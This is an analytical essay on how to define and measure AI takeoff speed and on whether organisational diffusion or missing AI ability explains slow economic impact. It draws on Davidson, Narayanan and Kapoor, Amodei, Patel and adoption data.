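In Davidson's sense, AI can "readily" perform a task if the engineering and changes to working practices that the task requires would be profitable, and if organisations that made them a priority could complete them within one year. This excludes tasks that AI could do only after people had spent years restructuring their work.

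Both conditions depend on firms as well as on AI. Suppose an AI can assess motor insurance claims, but a typical insurer would need eighteen months to digitise its files and rewrite its procedures. AI can't readily do this task. If a software company then sells a tool that cuts the work to nine months, AI can readily do it, even though no AI system has improved. Wages matter too, since a change that pays for itself where claims assessors earn $60,000 a year may not where they earn $6,000.

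Davidson's definition does not depend on whether firms choose to adopt AI. If an insurer could automate its claims in six months but never does, the percentage does not fall. The measure includes the cost of adopting AI and up to a year of the work involved, but excludes most of the adoption lag.

This choice can change the measured length of takeoff considerably. Suppose that in year 0 AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, but only if firms spent several years reorganising. In year 3, better AI could do the same 20% with less than a year of adjustment. In year 6, AI can do everything and fits into existing jobs about as easily as a new employee would. Capability takeoff lasts three years if one counts only what AI can readily do, and six if one counts everything it could do in principle. Davidson lists the practical barriers to automating part of a job as a reason the step from 20% to 100%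 could be very small. Slow-moving firms can therefore shorten capability takeoff on his measure while lengthening impact takeoff.

Some condition of this kind is hard to avoid, because without one, "AI can do this task" might mean that AI could do it in a world redesigned for the purpose, which would have little bearing on any real workplace. But the condition makes the percentage difficult to observe, and Davidson acknowledges that most of his capability measures are not straightforward to measure.

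### One scenario under each definition

Suppose AI goes from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in three years. Superintelligence follows nine months later. Firms, however, take ten years from the start to adopt AI for all of these tasks. Annual growth in world output rises in equal steps from 3% to 20% in the tenth year and stays there. At 20% a year, output doubles every 3.8 years.

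The compilation of definitions also includes one from the researcher Tobias Baumann, who defines takeoff by how quickly the share of economic activity due to autonomous AI systems rises. This measure is closer to adoption than any of the others.

| Definition | Curve | Result in the scenario | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | Capability | 9 months | Moderate |
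| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Capability, with some adoption | 3 years | Fast |
| Baumann: AI's share of economic activity | Adoption and economic impact | About 10 years | Soft |
| Davidson: growth from 5% to 20% a year | Economic impact | Almost 9 years | None fixed |
| Davidson: ratios of doubling times | Economic impact | 3.2, then 1.8, then about 1 | In between, then slow |
| Christiano: four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Economic impact | A four-year doubling, and no one-year doubling | Slow, or no takeoff |
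| Hanson: growth of the whole economy | Economic impact | Doubling time falls from 23 years to 3.8 | Well short of doubling in months |

Bostrom's capability measure starts at about the point where Davidson's ends, so a forecast of three years on one does not contradict a forecast of nine months on the other.

By the end of year 3, AI can do every cognitive task, but the world economy is only about 20% larger than at the start, and it would have grown 9% without AI. Someone who watched only output would see a boom but have little reason to think that AI had caught up with humans.

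Before takeoff, the doubling time in the scenario is 23.4 years. The next three are 7.3, 4.0 and 3.8 years. The ratio of the first to the second, 3.2, is below Davidson's threshold for a fast takeoff but above every ratio in his historical table. It depends partly on when the count begins, but no starting date raises it above about 3.7. By Christiano's test, the scenario is a slow takeoff if growth climbs to 100% a year in the distant future, and not a takeoff at all if growth stays at 20%.

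Baumann's measure can change with how time is counted, because he allows for "economic time", which adjusts for the rate of growth. Over the ten years, output grows as much as it would in 39 years at 3% annual growth, so the takeoff lasts about four decades in economic time.

### Agreeing on the facts and not on the label

Suppose Leila leads a safety team at an AI developer, Marek advises a labour ministry, and both accept every figure in this scenario. Leila calls the takeoff fast because her team has three years to learn how to control systems that can do any cognitive task. Marek calls it slow because the ministry has ten years to help people whose work is changing. She thinks he is complacent, and he thinks she is alarmist. But they make the same predictions, including 11.5% growth in year 5, so no observation could settle their argument.

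Davidson's forecast can also be labelled either fast or slow, because progress can be gradual and still very quick. His slides give a median of about three years for the step from 20% to 100% and describe this as "pretty fast". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* notes that some people, including the blog's author, had previously called this slow takeoff, and that Davidson considers the name a mistake.

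People have also come to use "slow" to describe the shape of a curve. The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to using the word for smooth progress, which may well reach its end at an earlier date because AI starts helping with AI development earlier. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Those words separate shape from speed, but they don't specify which curve is smooth or sharp. In the scenario above, capability could jump three times in three years while output growth rose smoothly throughout.

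One commenter on the post prefers to state durations, and lists several. The first runs from the earliest AI useful enough to transform the world to AI that is generally superhuman, so both ends are levels of capability. Another runs from huge effects on the world, such as much higher growth, to very superhuman AI. It starts on the impact curve and ends on the capability curve, so a long adoption lag could make it negative. If "huge effects" means growth of 15% a year, the scenario reaches superintelligence more than three years before this interval would start. A second commenter measures from when senior officials realize that AGI is coming to when AI systems could take over the world if they wanted to. That interval is useful for planning government action, but as the commenter says, it depends on who is in government.

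Yudkowsky and Christiano expected different things to happen, so better labels would not have ended their debate. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Christiano expected companies to be spending trillions of dollars on AI research, and probably earning trillions, well before AI reached its full power.

Cotra suspects that much of the present dispute over AI risk also comes from a factual disagreement of this kind. In Planned Obsolescence she writes that many people who worry little about catastrophe probably expect AGI very soon but expect it to take very long to transform the physical world. She proposes to measure takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, happen in each calendar year after AI automates the intellectual work of science. People with a "fast" view expect AI to improve itself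 for some months with little visible effect, then deliver centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or days. People with a "slow" view expect the change to take years because robots and factories have to be automated too. Sceptics expect research to speed up modestly, if at all. These three groups would predict different batteries, materials and spacecraft for the following decade, however they defined takeoff.

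## The view that diffusion sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for a slow transformation in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if its capability keeps rising fast. By "normal", they mean that AI will spread through society by the same slow processes as earlier technologies, with people in control of it. They consider this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still have large effects.

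### Four stages at four speeds

Their argument depends on dividing technological change into invention (new methods), innovation (products built on them) and diffusion. In his slides, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, because people can learn to use a tool long before the organisations and laws around them change. He gives each stage its own measure and speed limits.

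| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd onto the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Capable models are not yet reliable products |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
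| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

For any one capability, the stages run mostly in sequence, so the slowest accounts for most of the wait. Suppose a new method takes one year to invent and two to turn into a product. People then take five years to learn to use it, and organisations and laws take fifteen to adapt, for a total of 23 years. If faster AI research cut the invention time to zero, the full effect would still take 22 years.

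### Reliability and the sepsis tool

A method can do well in tests and badly in use. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, Prospect reports, is hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, built such a tool, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared its scores with what happened in nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. According to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, the tool ranked patients correctly by risk 63% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and Epic's fact sheet listed 76% to 83%.

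Epic's sepsis model missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis, according to a study that Jercich describes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study. The model also raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients, yet MedCity News (2021) reports that it caught only 7% of the cases that clinicians had missed.

Part of the discrepancy came from the data. Epic's model used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and billing practices differ, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A later study of several health systems, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the tool did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Each hospital therefore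 has to test the tool on its own patients, which takes time.

The case supports only part of the argument. The Michigan researchers described their work as the first independent validation of the tool, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool before then, so safety concerns did not hold back adoption, but its poor reliability delayed the benefit.

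Small error rates matter more in long tasks. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. It correctly completes 90% of ten-step jobs but only 37% of hundred-step jobs. If the firm can't tell which jobs went wrong, someone has to check them all, and the checking may cost more than the agent saves.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Narayanan's example is the bar exam, which AI can pass, although lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that very few evaluated capability rigorously. Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* adds that scores keep improving while real-world applications are much less effective.

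Even a valid test of a task may be a poor guide to performance in a job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Projections now show radiology growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He does not think the projected growth is due to any known ability at which radiologists beat AI.

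If a test has poor construct validity, one can't infer how useful an AI is from its score. The AI may be less useful than the score implies, or more useful, since a bad test can also miss abilities. To learn whether a legal research tool helps lawyers, someone has to give it to some of them and not to others, and compare their work.

### Redesigning work around the tool

Some hospitals got value from sepsis software after they reorganised. At one health system, Epic's tool produced about 30 false alarms for every correct one when staff used it as the company directed. Bjarnason explains in *AI in healthcare* that it became useful only when a dedicated team began to monitor the alerts and warn other staff. At Duke University's hospital, which used a different system called Sepsis Watch, nurses had to work out how to tell doctors who outranked them about the risk scores. The Social Science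 Research Council notes that such work is often hidden and undervalued.

AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* defends Epic's tool on similar grounds, objecting that a validation study tests a model "in a vacuum" and ignores places where the system has helped patients. This criticism is fair if the Michigan study is treated as a verdict on the tool. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it implies that the benefit depends on the process around the software.

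Their historical model for this is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. In the 1920s, manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the decade before. David attributed about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

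The delay came more from the factory buildings than from the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts in place, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often in cheaper single-storey buildings. Owners whose old plants still ran well had little reason to rebuild.

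AI is software, so it can spread without new factories. Anthropic (2025) cites AI's ability to run on existing digital infrastructure as one reason for its rapid spread, and estimates that AI reached adoption rates in two years that the internet took around five to reach. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) draws the same contrast with electricity and steam power, and finds that 80% of students at one elite college used AI within two years of ChatGPT's release.

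Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". Instant access removes one barrier and has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but how long people use AI and what they use it for matter more. Their original essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Assuming that an hour of AI use saves about 15 minutes, the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

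*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, replies that such surveys leave out businesses that connect AI directly to their own software, and that they probably miss the heaviest users. It treats social media, search and smartphones as better comparisons than the personal computer, and all three spread within years.

Students are an easy case because they can change how they write an essay without anyone's permission. Changing a hospital ward's routines is harder. But redrawing a workflow is cheaper than pulling down a factory, so the forty years that electrification took is probably too long an estimate for office work, though nobody knows by how much.

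### Learning that comes only from use

Narayanan thinks that AI developers have learned most of what they can from text on the internet, and that AI now has to "learn by doing". Innovation then depends on adoption as well as leading to it. For example, self-driving cars have to handle rare situations, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand around a fallen tree. Developers discover many of these situations only by putting cars on the road, but they can't safely deploy many cars until the cars can handle them. They therefore have to expand in small steps, which is one reason self-driving took decades.

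Developers can sometimes buy the experience instead. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) proposes paying enough people to record themselves doing a job, then training the next model on the recordings. This could work well for tasks that experts repeat often, such as preparing tax returns. It would work less well where the AI's presence changes the situation. For example, nobody can record how doctors respond to an AI's warnings before an AI has given any.

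### How long earlier technologies took

The broadest historical evidence comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag varied widely between countries and technologies. It was shorter for newer technologies.

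The 45-year average is a poor forecast for AI. Comin and Hobijn's "adoption lag" is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and ChatGPT reached much of the world within months. Their figure is therefore little help in estimating the time from arrival to regular use by, say, a quarter of firms. The trend towards shorter lags is also some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

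Even after firms adopt a technology, its effect may not show in official figures. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A new general-purpose technology requires investment in training, procedures and reorganisation, most of which national accounts do not count as output. Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year. It assigns ten people to redesign its procedures around AI, and output falls to 90 units. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm is building something valuable. The next year all 100 people work in production and make 115 units. Measured productivity is now 15% above its starting point, partly because of an investment the statistics never recorded. On a chart, the fall and later rise form a J.

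The three economists estimated that correcting for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

Both sides can cite the J-curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that the absence of economy-wide effects from AI so far fits either slow integration or the early part of the curve. According to the paper, those who expect rapid diffusion argue that electricity also produced no measurable gains for decades and still proved transformative. Weak productivity figures alone are therefore poor evidence for either side. Records of the hours firms spend on retraining and reorganising would be more informative, because a J-curve requires that investment and a simple lack of effect does not.

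### Could AI remove the barriers itself?

The most serious objection to the historical comparison is that a sufficiently capable AI might redesign the organisation using it, something electric motors could not do for factories. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, proponents of rapid diffusion expect highly capable systems to adapt to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job.

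This has already begun in software. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of social media feeds, where better models had not removed the need for people to write up to a million lines of supporting code. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counters that some companies now write little code by hand and that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. These examples weaken the claim that building products must be slow, but they do not show that AI can decide what a product should do or persuade a hospital to accept it.

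Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits lie outside the AI system, so a better system can't remove them. They point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also argue that earlier software has sped up many of the steps that AI can now improve, and that regulation often keeps the real bottlenecks in place. In law and science, competition can cancel out the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer filings, neither side is better off and the judge has more to read.

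The strength of this reply depends on how much of the delay comes from work that AI could do. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to adapt to AI: seven for work such as cleaning data and writing procedures, and three for getting approval from regulators and staff. AI that did all the work instantly would cut the delay to three years. If approval took seven years and the work took three, the delay would still be seven years. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that approval and coordination dominate, and their examples make this plausible for regulated fields. It is less plausible for a small design firm, whose owner can quickly change how it operates.

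Critics also object that past technologies were not agents. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that earlier technologies complemented thinking while AI "emulates it", so electricity may be the wrong comparison. theahura thinks the dispute depends on whether AI can do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it could, new firms staffed almost entirely by AI might take customers from old ones, and the old firms' slow reorganisation would matter much less. But the new firms would still need licences, premises and customers who trusted them.

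Jotwell puts the burden of proof on those who predict a break with history. That is a reasonable starting point, but it can't settle the matter, because people disagree about whether the history of tools applies to something that might act as a worker.

### What the view predicts, and what would count against it

If every capability took exactly 22 years to affect the economy, the impact curve would be as steep as the capability curve, but 22 years later. To argue that the transformation will be gradual, Narayanan and Kapoor need a stronger claim, that organisations and institutions can absorb only so much change each year. Suppose AI advances four steps a year and firms can absorb one. After 8 years, firms are at the level AI reached in year 2, a lag of 6 years. After 16 years, the lag is 12 years. On this view, faster AI progress widens the gap between the curves.

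Firms may be able to skip steps, however. A hospital that buys its first AI system in year 8 can buy the newest one, just as a country without telephone lines can go straight to mobile phones. The widening lag therefore depends on whether later systems require the skills and procedures that organisations learn with early ones.

If the lag shrank as AI became more capable, that would be evidence against the view, provided the lag was measured at the same threshold of regular use and in fields where errors do serious harm. If hospitals, courts or banks handed consequential decisions to AI within a year or two of it becoming reliable enough to make them, and measurable effects followed soon after, an estimate of decades would look far too long.

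Neither a new breakthrough in capability nor a disappointing model would count as a test of this view. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged, which they found strange because their argument does not depend on progress slowing down. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes their plan to track when AI agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large real-world effects. They accept that their claims about other barriers will face a much harder test once agents cross them.

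GPT-5 also provided some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day, which they cite as a sign of slow diffusion. Use of thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, so a product change overcame what had looked like a slow human habit.

The core of their thesis, which they call "almost tautological", is that a long causal chain connects capability to social impact and that people can intervene along it. Few would deny this, but one can accept it without accepting their much bolder forecast that the impact will take decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that they may be completely right about diffusion, but still rejects the word "normal" because slow adoption is a fact about institutions and not the technology.

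Narayanan and Kapoor have revised parts of their account. They had dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but in the guide they say this was wrong. Expensive computers and slow connections once gave people years to get used to the internet before they had to decide about it, whereas each new AI capability reaches them immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit they should have said more about self-improving AI.

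Their timescale has not changed. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades. The essays that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* extend the framework to legal services and software engineering, and one from June 2026 argues that AI will not replace software engineers. Another, from August, reports that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. This matters because AI research may be an exception to slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

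## The view that adoption is fast but not instant

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that organisations delay the effects of AI, but he expects the delay to last years, not decades. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that the ability of AI models grows exponentially and that the spread of AI through the economy is another fast exponential that follows behind. He expects AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies, "but not infinitely fast".

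This puts him between people who cite slow diffusion as a reason to dismiss AI and people who expect self-improving AI to transform everything almost at once. His main evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year since 2023. He doesn't think even a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for a very large number of brilliant AI workers, would sell without limit. He guesses sales of such a product might grow three to ten times a year, even once they were in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

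Growth like that can't last long. Patel puts total wages at more than $50 trillion a year. Starting from $100 billion a year, AI sales would reach that level in under three years if they grew tenfold a year, and in under six if they grew threefold. Customers probably wouldn't pay as much for AI as for the people it replaced, so sales would level off sooner. Amodei accepts that growth has to slow, and his exponential is best understood as the steep early part of an S-curve.

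### Why a start-up gets the tool first

Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, is easy to install and as useful to a developer at a large company as to one at a start-up. Yet Amodei says that start-ups and keen individuals adopt such tools many months earlier than large companies such as food sellers.

At the large company, lawyers have to approve the purchase, security and compliance staff have to check the tool, and someone has to set up access for everyone. Senior executives, who may know little about AI, have to decide whether the tool is worth, say, $50 million. They then explain the decision to managers two levels down and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. Old software also causes delay. For example, a program that checks code before release may not work with the new tool. The AI could rewrite that program, but someone has to tell it to.

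Narayanan and Kapoor describe similar barriers, but Amodei thinks a sufficiently valuable product can shorten the delay. He says some firms already skip part of their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code. But no customer can skip the time it takes to manufacture a new drug and get it approved. He notes that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that polio vaccination is still incomplete after decades. He expects adoption in most of the economy to be easier than polio vaccination has been.

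He guesses that the "geniuses" could exist within one or two years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow a year or two later. He allows for a delay of up to five years but doubts it will take that long. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic buys less computing power than his forecast of capability alone would justify.

### Davidson's forecast for aligned AI

Tom Davidson forecast in 2023 that adoption would rise more slowly than capability. He thought AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years, but that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. The ten-year figure assumes that the AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what people intend.

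Davidson gave three reasons for the longer period. New technologies usually take decades to have a noticeable effect on economic growth. Workers and organisations that AI is about to replace will try to block it. And people will hesitate, rightly in his view, to hand over almost all decisions to AI, even with strong evidence that it is safe. As long as people insist on approving what AI does, the speed of human decisions limits its effect.

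He was not confident in this forecast, and he also saw ways for deployment to go faster. A developer might prefer to use its best AI to speed up its own research, and sell little until it had a superhuman system to release. Such a system might overcome barriers that had stopped weaker ones, for instance by giving regulators honest and convincing reasons to let it cure diseases. Adoption would then start later but rise much faster.

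Amodei's and Davidson's figures measure different intervals. A few trillion dollars is less than a tenth of the world's wages, so Amodei's milestone could come before Davidson's ten years begin. Their growth rates are still hard to reconcile. On an S-curve like the one in Chen's model, with a ceiling of 100%, a rise from 20% to 95% in ten years implies early growth of about 54% a year, while Amodei envisions 200% to 900% a year. Both could be right if adoption began very fast and then slowed sharply, perhaps because software companies adopted AI immediately while hospitals and courts resisted.

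### Patel's comparison with a new employee

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls the appeal to diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He thinks people use it to avoid admitting that AI models lack the abilities most work requires.

Patel compares AI with a newly hired person. An AI can read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes. Employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, but a firm that has tested one copy of a model can run as many more copies as it likes. AI should therefore be easier to take on than a person. Since firms hire people all the time even though it is harder, Patel concludes that they would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it could do the same work.

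Patel thinks the main ability models lack is learning on the job. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that developers could easily train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and most jobs involve many such small tasks, so training a model for each would cost more than it saved. A person learns these tasks from experience and a few corrections. Patel had the same problem when he asked models to choose the best clips from a transcript. They did "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he couldn't teach them to improve as he could an employee.

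The comparison with hiring works well for an AI that could replace a whole worker, but less well for one that can do a third of the work in many people's jobs. To use the second kind, a firm has to divide up its work differently, which it doesn't have to do when it fills a vacancy. Firms also have long-established contracts, training and liability rules for employees, but few for AI.

Patel also overstates the revenue gap when he writes that AI developers earn ten thousand times too little. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, from late 2025, puts AI revenue at about $50 billion a year, which is a thousandth of $50 trillion. But even a thousandfold gap is far too large for legal delays to explain.

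### Evans on products that people don't need

The technology analyst Benedict Evans offers another explanation in *How will OpenAI compete?* He suspects that OpenAI talks about a "capability gap" to avoid admitting that it lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that meets a need well enough for people to keep using it. He points out that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of under three a day. These users didn't need a purchasing department's approval to use it more.

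Evans thinks a better model might not help. Someone who can't think of anything to ask ChatGPT this week may have the same difficulty with a cleverer version next week. That person may instead need a product built around a particular task. If so, use could stay low even when the models are capable and people have had plenty of time to adopt them.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei told Patel that diffusion is real and is not caused only by the models' limits. His best example is Claude Code. A start-up and a large food company can buy it on the same day, so the tool's limits alone can't easily explain why the food company starts using it months later. They could explain part of the delay if the tool does worse on the food company's older and more tangled code.

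Amodei attributed the gap partly to the models, not only to customers. When Patel complained that people talk as if AGI were already here and only had to diffuse, Amodei said he didn't believe it was here. He added that models are not yet reliable enough at operating a computer through its screen, and that this is "actually blocking deployment".

Amodei replied that a model can read a firm's entire codebase before it starts work, and so learn at once what might take a new programmer six months. Patel thought programming was a special case, because code is a written record of most of what a newcomer has to know. He seems right about jobs such as video editing, where much of the knowledge is one person's taste. Firms could write more of it down, but that would also take time.

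Amodei and Patel come closest to disagreeing directly about what would happen if AI stopped improving. At a summit in India the same month, according to Voice&Data's *AI Impact Summit* (2026), Amodei said that the economic impact of existing technology "could be much greater than it is". In June 2025, Patel (2025) had argued that if progress stopped, the systems of the day would not transform the economy far more than the internet did. He blamed the abilities they lacked, not "stodgy" managers. Both could be right, since AI's impact could grow a great deal and still be smaller than the internet's.

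### Telling the explanations apart

Slow adoption, missing ability and a poor product lead to different predictions about who uses AI and when.

| What to observe | Slow adoption | Missing ability | Poor product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better model arrives and firms reorganise nothing | Use rises gradually | Use jumps | Use hardly changes |
| A model stays the same for years | Use keeps growing | Use soon levels off | Use levels off until someone builds a better product |
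| New firms have no old systems | They use far more AI than old firms in the same business | They use about as much | They use about as much |
| People have tried AI | They carry on and use it more | Many stop, or use it for little | Many stop, or use it for little |

Better models seem to attract spending. Anthropic published its IPO prospectus in October 2026, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This is weaker evidence of a jump in AI use than it appears, because customers who switch to the newest model for the same work raise the percentage without using AI more.

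Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the drop largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals' models, though he also mentions a possible seasonal dip. If customers moved to a rival, total AI use may not have changed.

Figures for the whole market are harder to interpret. Big Technology, citing data from the financial technology company Ramp, reports that business spending on tokens did not grow in August or September 2026. But OpenAI had cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, so the same spending could buy more use.

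Firms that have already connected AI to their software can change models quickly. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models (which anyone can download) processed 13% of text traffic in April and more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak. This suggests that the slow part for such firms was connecting AI to their software in the first place. The shift doesn't show that new abilities increase use, because the open models were generally cheaper, not better.

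Nobody seems to have properly measured whether use of an unchanged model keeps growing, since developers replace their models every few months. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even counting those who had cut back or left. But these customers had gained both a year's experience and better models, and either could have increased their spending. Researchers could separate the two effects by following firms that keep running one version of an open model.

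A slowdown at the frontier would provide the same test on a larger scale. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that a slowdown would give firms time to use the AI they already have. It reports that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. It also blames organisational bottlenecks for a METR trial's finding that experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools. But those programmers had access to the tools and knew the code well, so the trial is better evidence that the tools of the time were not capable enough.

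### New firms, and people who stop

Reports that newcomers use more AI are mostly impressions. Kantrowitz (2026), in *AI and the Age of Individual Empowerment*, writes that individuals were getting results from AI agents while large companies struggled with habits, security and lawyers, though he also lists the technology's limits among the companies' problems. In the Census Bureau's surveys, large firms use AI more than small ones, so being small is not enough to make a firm use more AI. A fair test would compare new and old firms of similar size in the same industry.

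Anthropic's own staff face few of the usual barriers to adoption, because they don't have to persuade anyone to buy the tool. In a 2025 study, Anthropic reported that its engineers and researchers used Claude in 60% of their work. A summary of the study, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, adds that they had used it in 28% a year earlier, and that most of them could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Such heavy use suggests that barriers hold back other firms. But Claude apparently still lacked the ability to do most of the work on its own, even where those barriers hardly existed. Newer models have probably raised both figures.

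AI use in America seemed to stall or even fall in late 2025, but business adoption later picked up again. Mint reported a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September, and another in which daily use rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year. Ramp's figure for AI use among American firms had levelled off at about 40%. By September 2026, Ramp found that 55.9% of businesses paid for AI.

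Surveys like these can't show how many individuals stop using AI unless they follow the same people over time. Anthropic's retention figure can't show this either, because it measures spending. If 90 of 100 equal customers left and the other ten each spent 90 times as much, retention would still be 900%. Evans's figures suggest that many consumers remain light users.

### What firms say holds them back

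Interviews give more direct evidence about causes. Anthropic's economists held 66 interviews at 58 American firms and examined nearly 300 uses of AI, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. The most valuable uses almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines, and firms that only handed out licences usually gained little, which supports the slow-adoption explanation.

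Inc. Russia reports that firms had no tangible benefit yet from 19% of the uses in the study. This included 5% where checking the AI's work had cancelled out the time saved, 6% where other stages of the work limited the gain, and 8% where the effect was unclear. Interviewees mentioned regulators only four times, compared with 49 mentions of the volume of AI output that people had to review, 43 of resistance from staff and 42 of the need for expert checks.

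Inc. Russia concludes that AI's lack of ability was not among the main obstacles. But part of the burden of checking AI's work exists because AI makes mistakes, and the rest comes from habit or fear. At one firm, staff spent more than ten minutes checking each application when two would have been enough. The firm had hoped that AI would let it avoid 90% of its planned hiring for that work. Another firm abandoned a deployed agent because employees resisted it.

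All 58 firms were Anthropic's customers, so the study leaves out any that tried AI and found it useless. Surveys by companies that sell AI can also give a rosier picture than others. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 80% of organisations say their investments in agents already bring measurable returns. In a survey by the research company Gartner, cited by Big Technology, only 13% of chief information officers think their organisations have gained significant or transformational value from AI. The questions differ, since a measurable return can still be small.

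### How much each explanation can account for

Anthropic, like OpenAI and Microsoft, has a commercial interest in the idea that users are the bottleneck. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticizes OpenAI for not acknowledging that AI may not be ready for use everywhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the AI companies that invest the most are often the ones with the boldest forecasts, so their spending is not independent confirmation. Amodei's admission that AI's weak computer use blocks deployment is more credible because it goes against his commercial interest.

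Most of the gap between current AI use and the automation of all office work exists because AI can't yet do the work. Anthropic's engineers faced few barriers to using AI, and their work suits it unusually well. If they could fully hand over at most a fifth of that work in 2025, slow adoption can't explain the other four fifths. Patel is largely right about this, and Amodei hardly disagrees.

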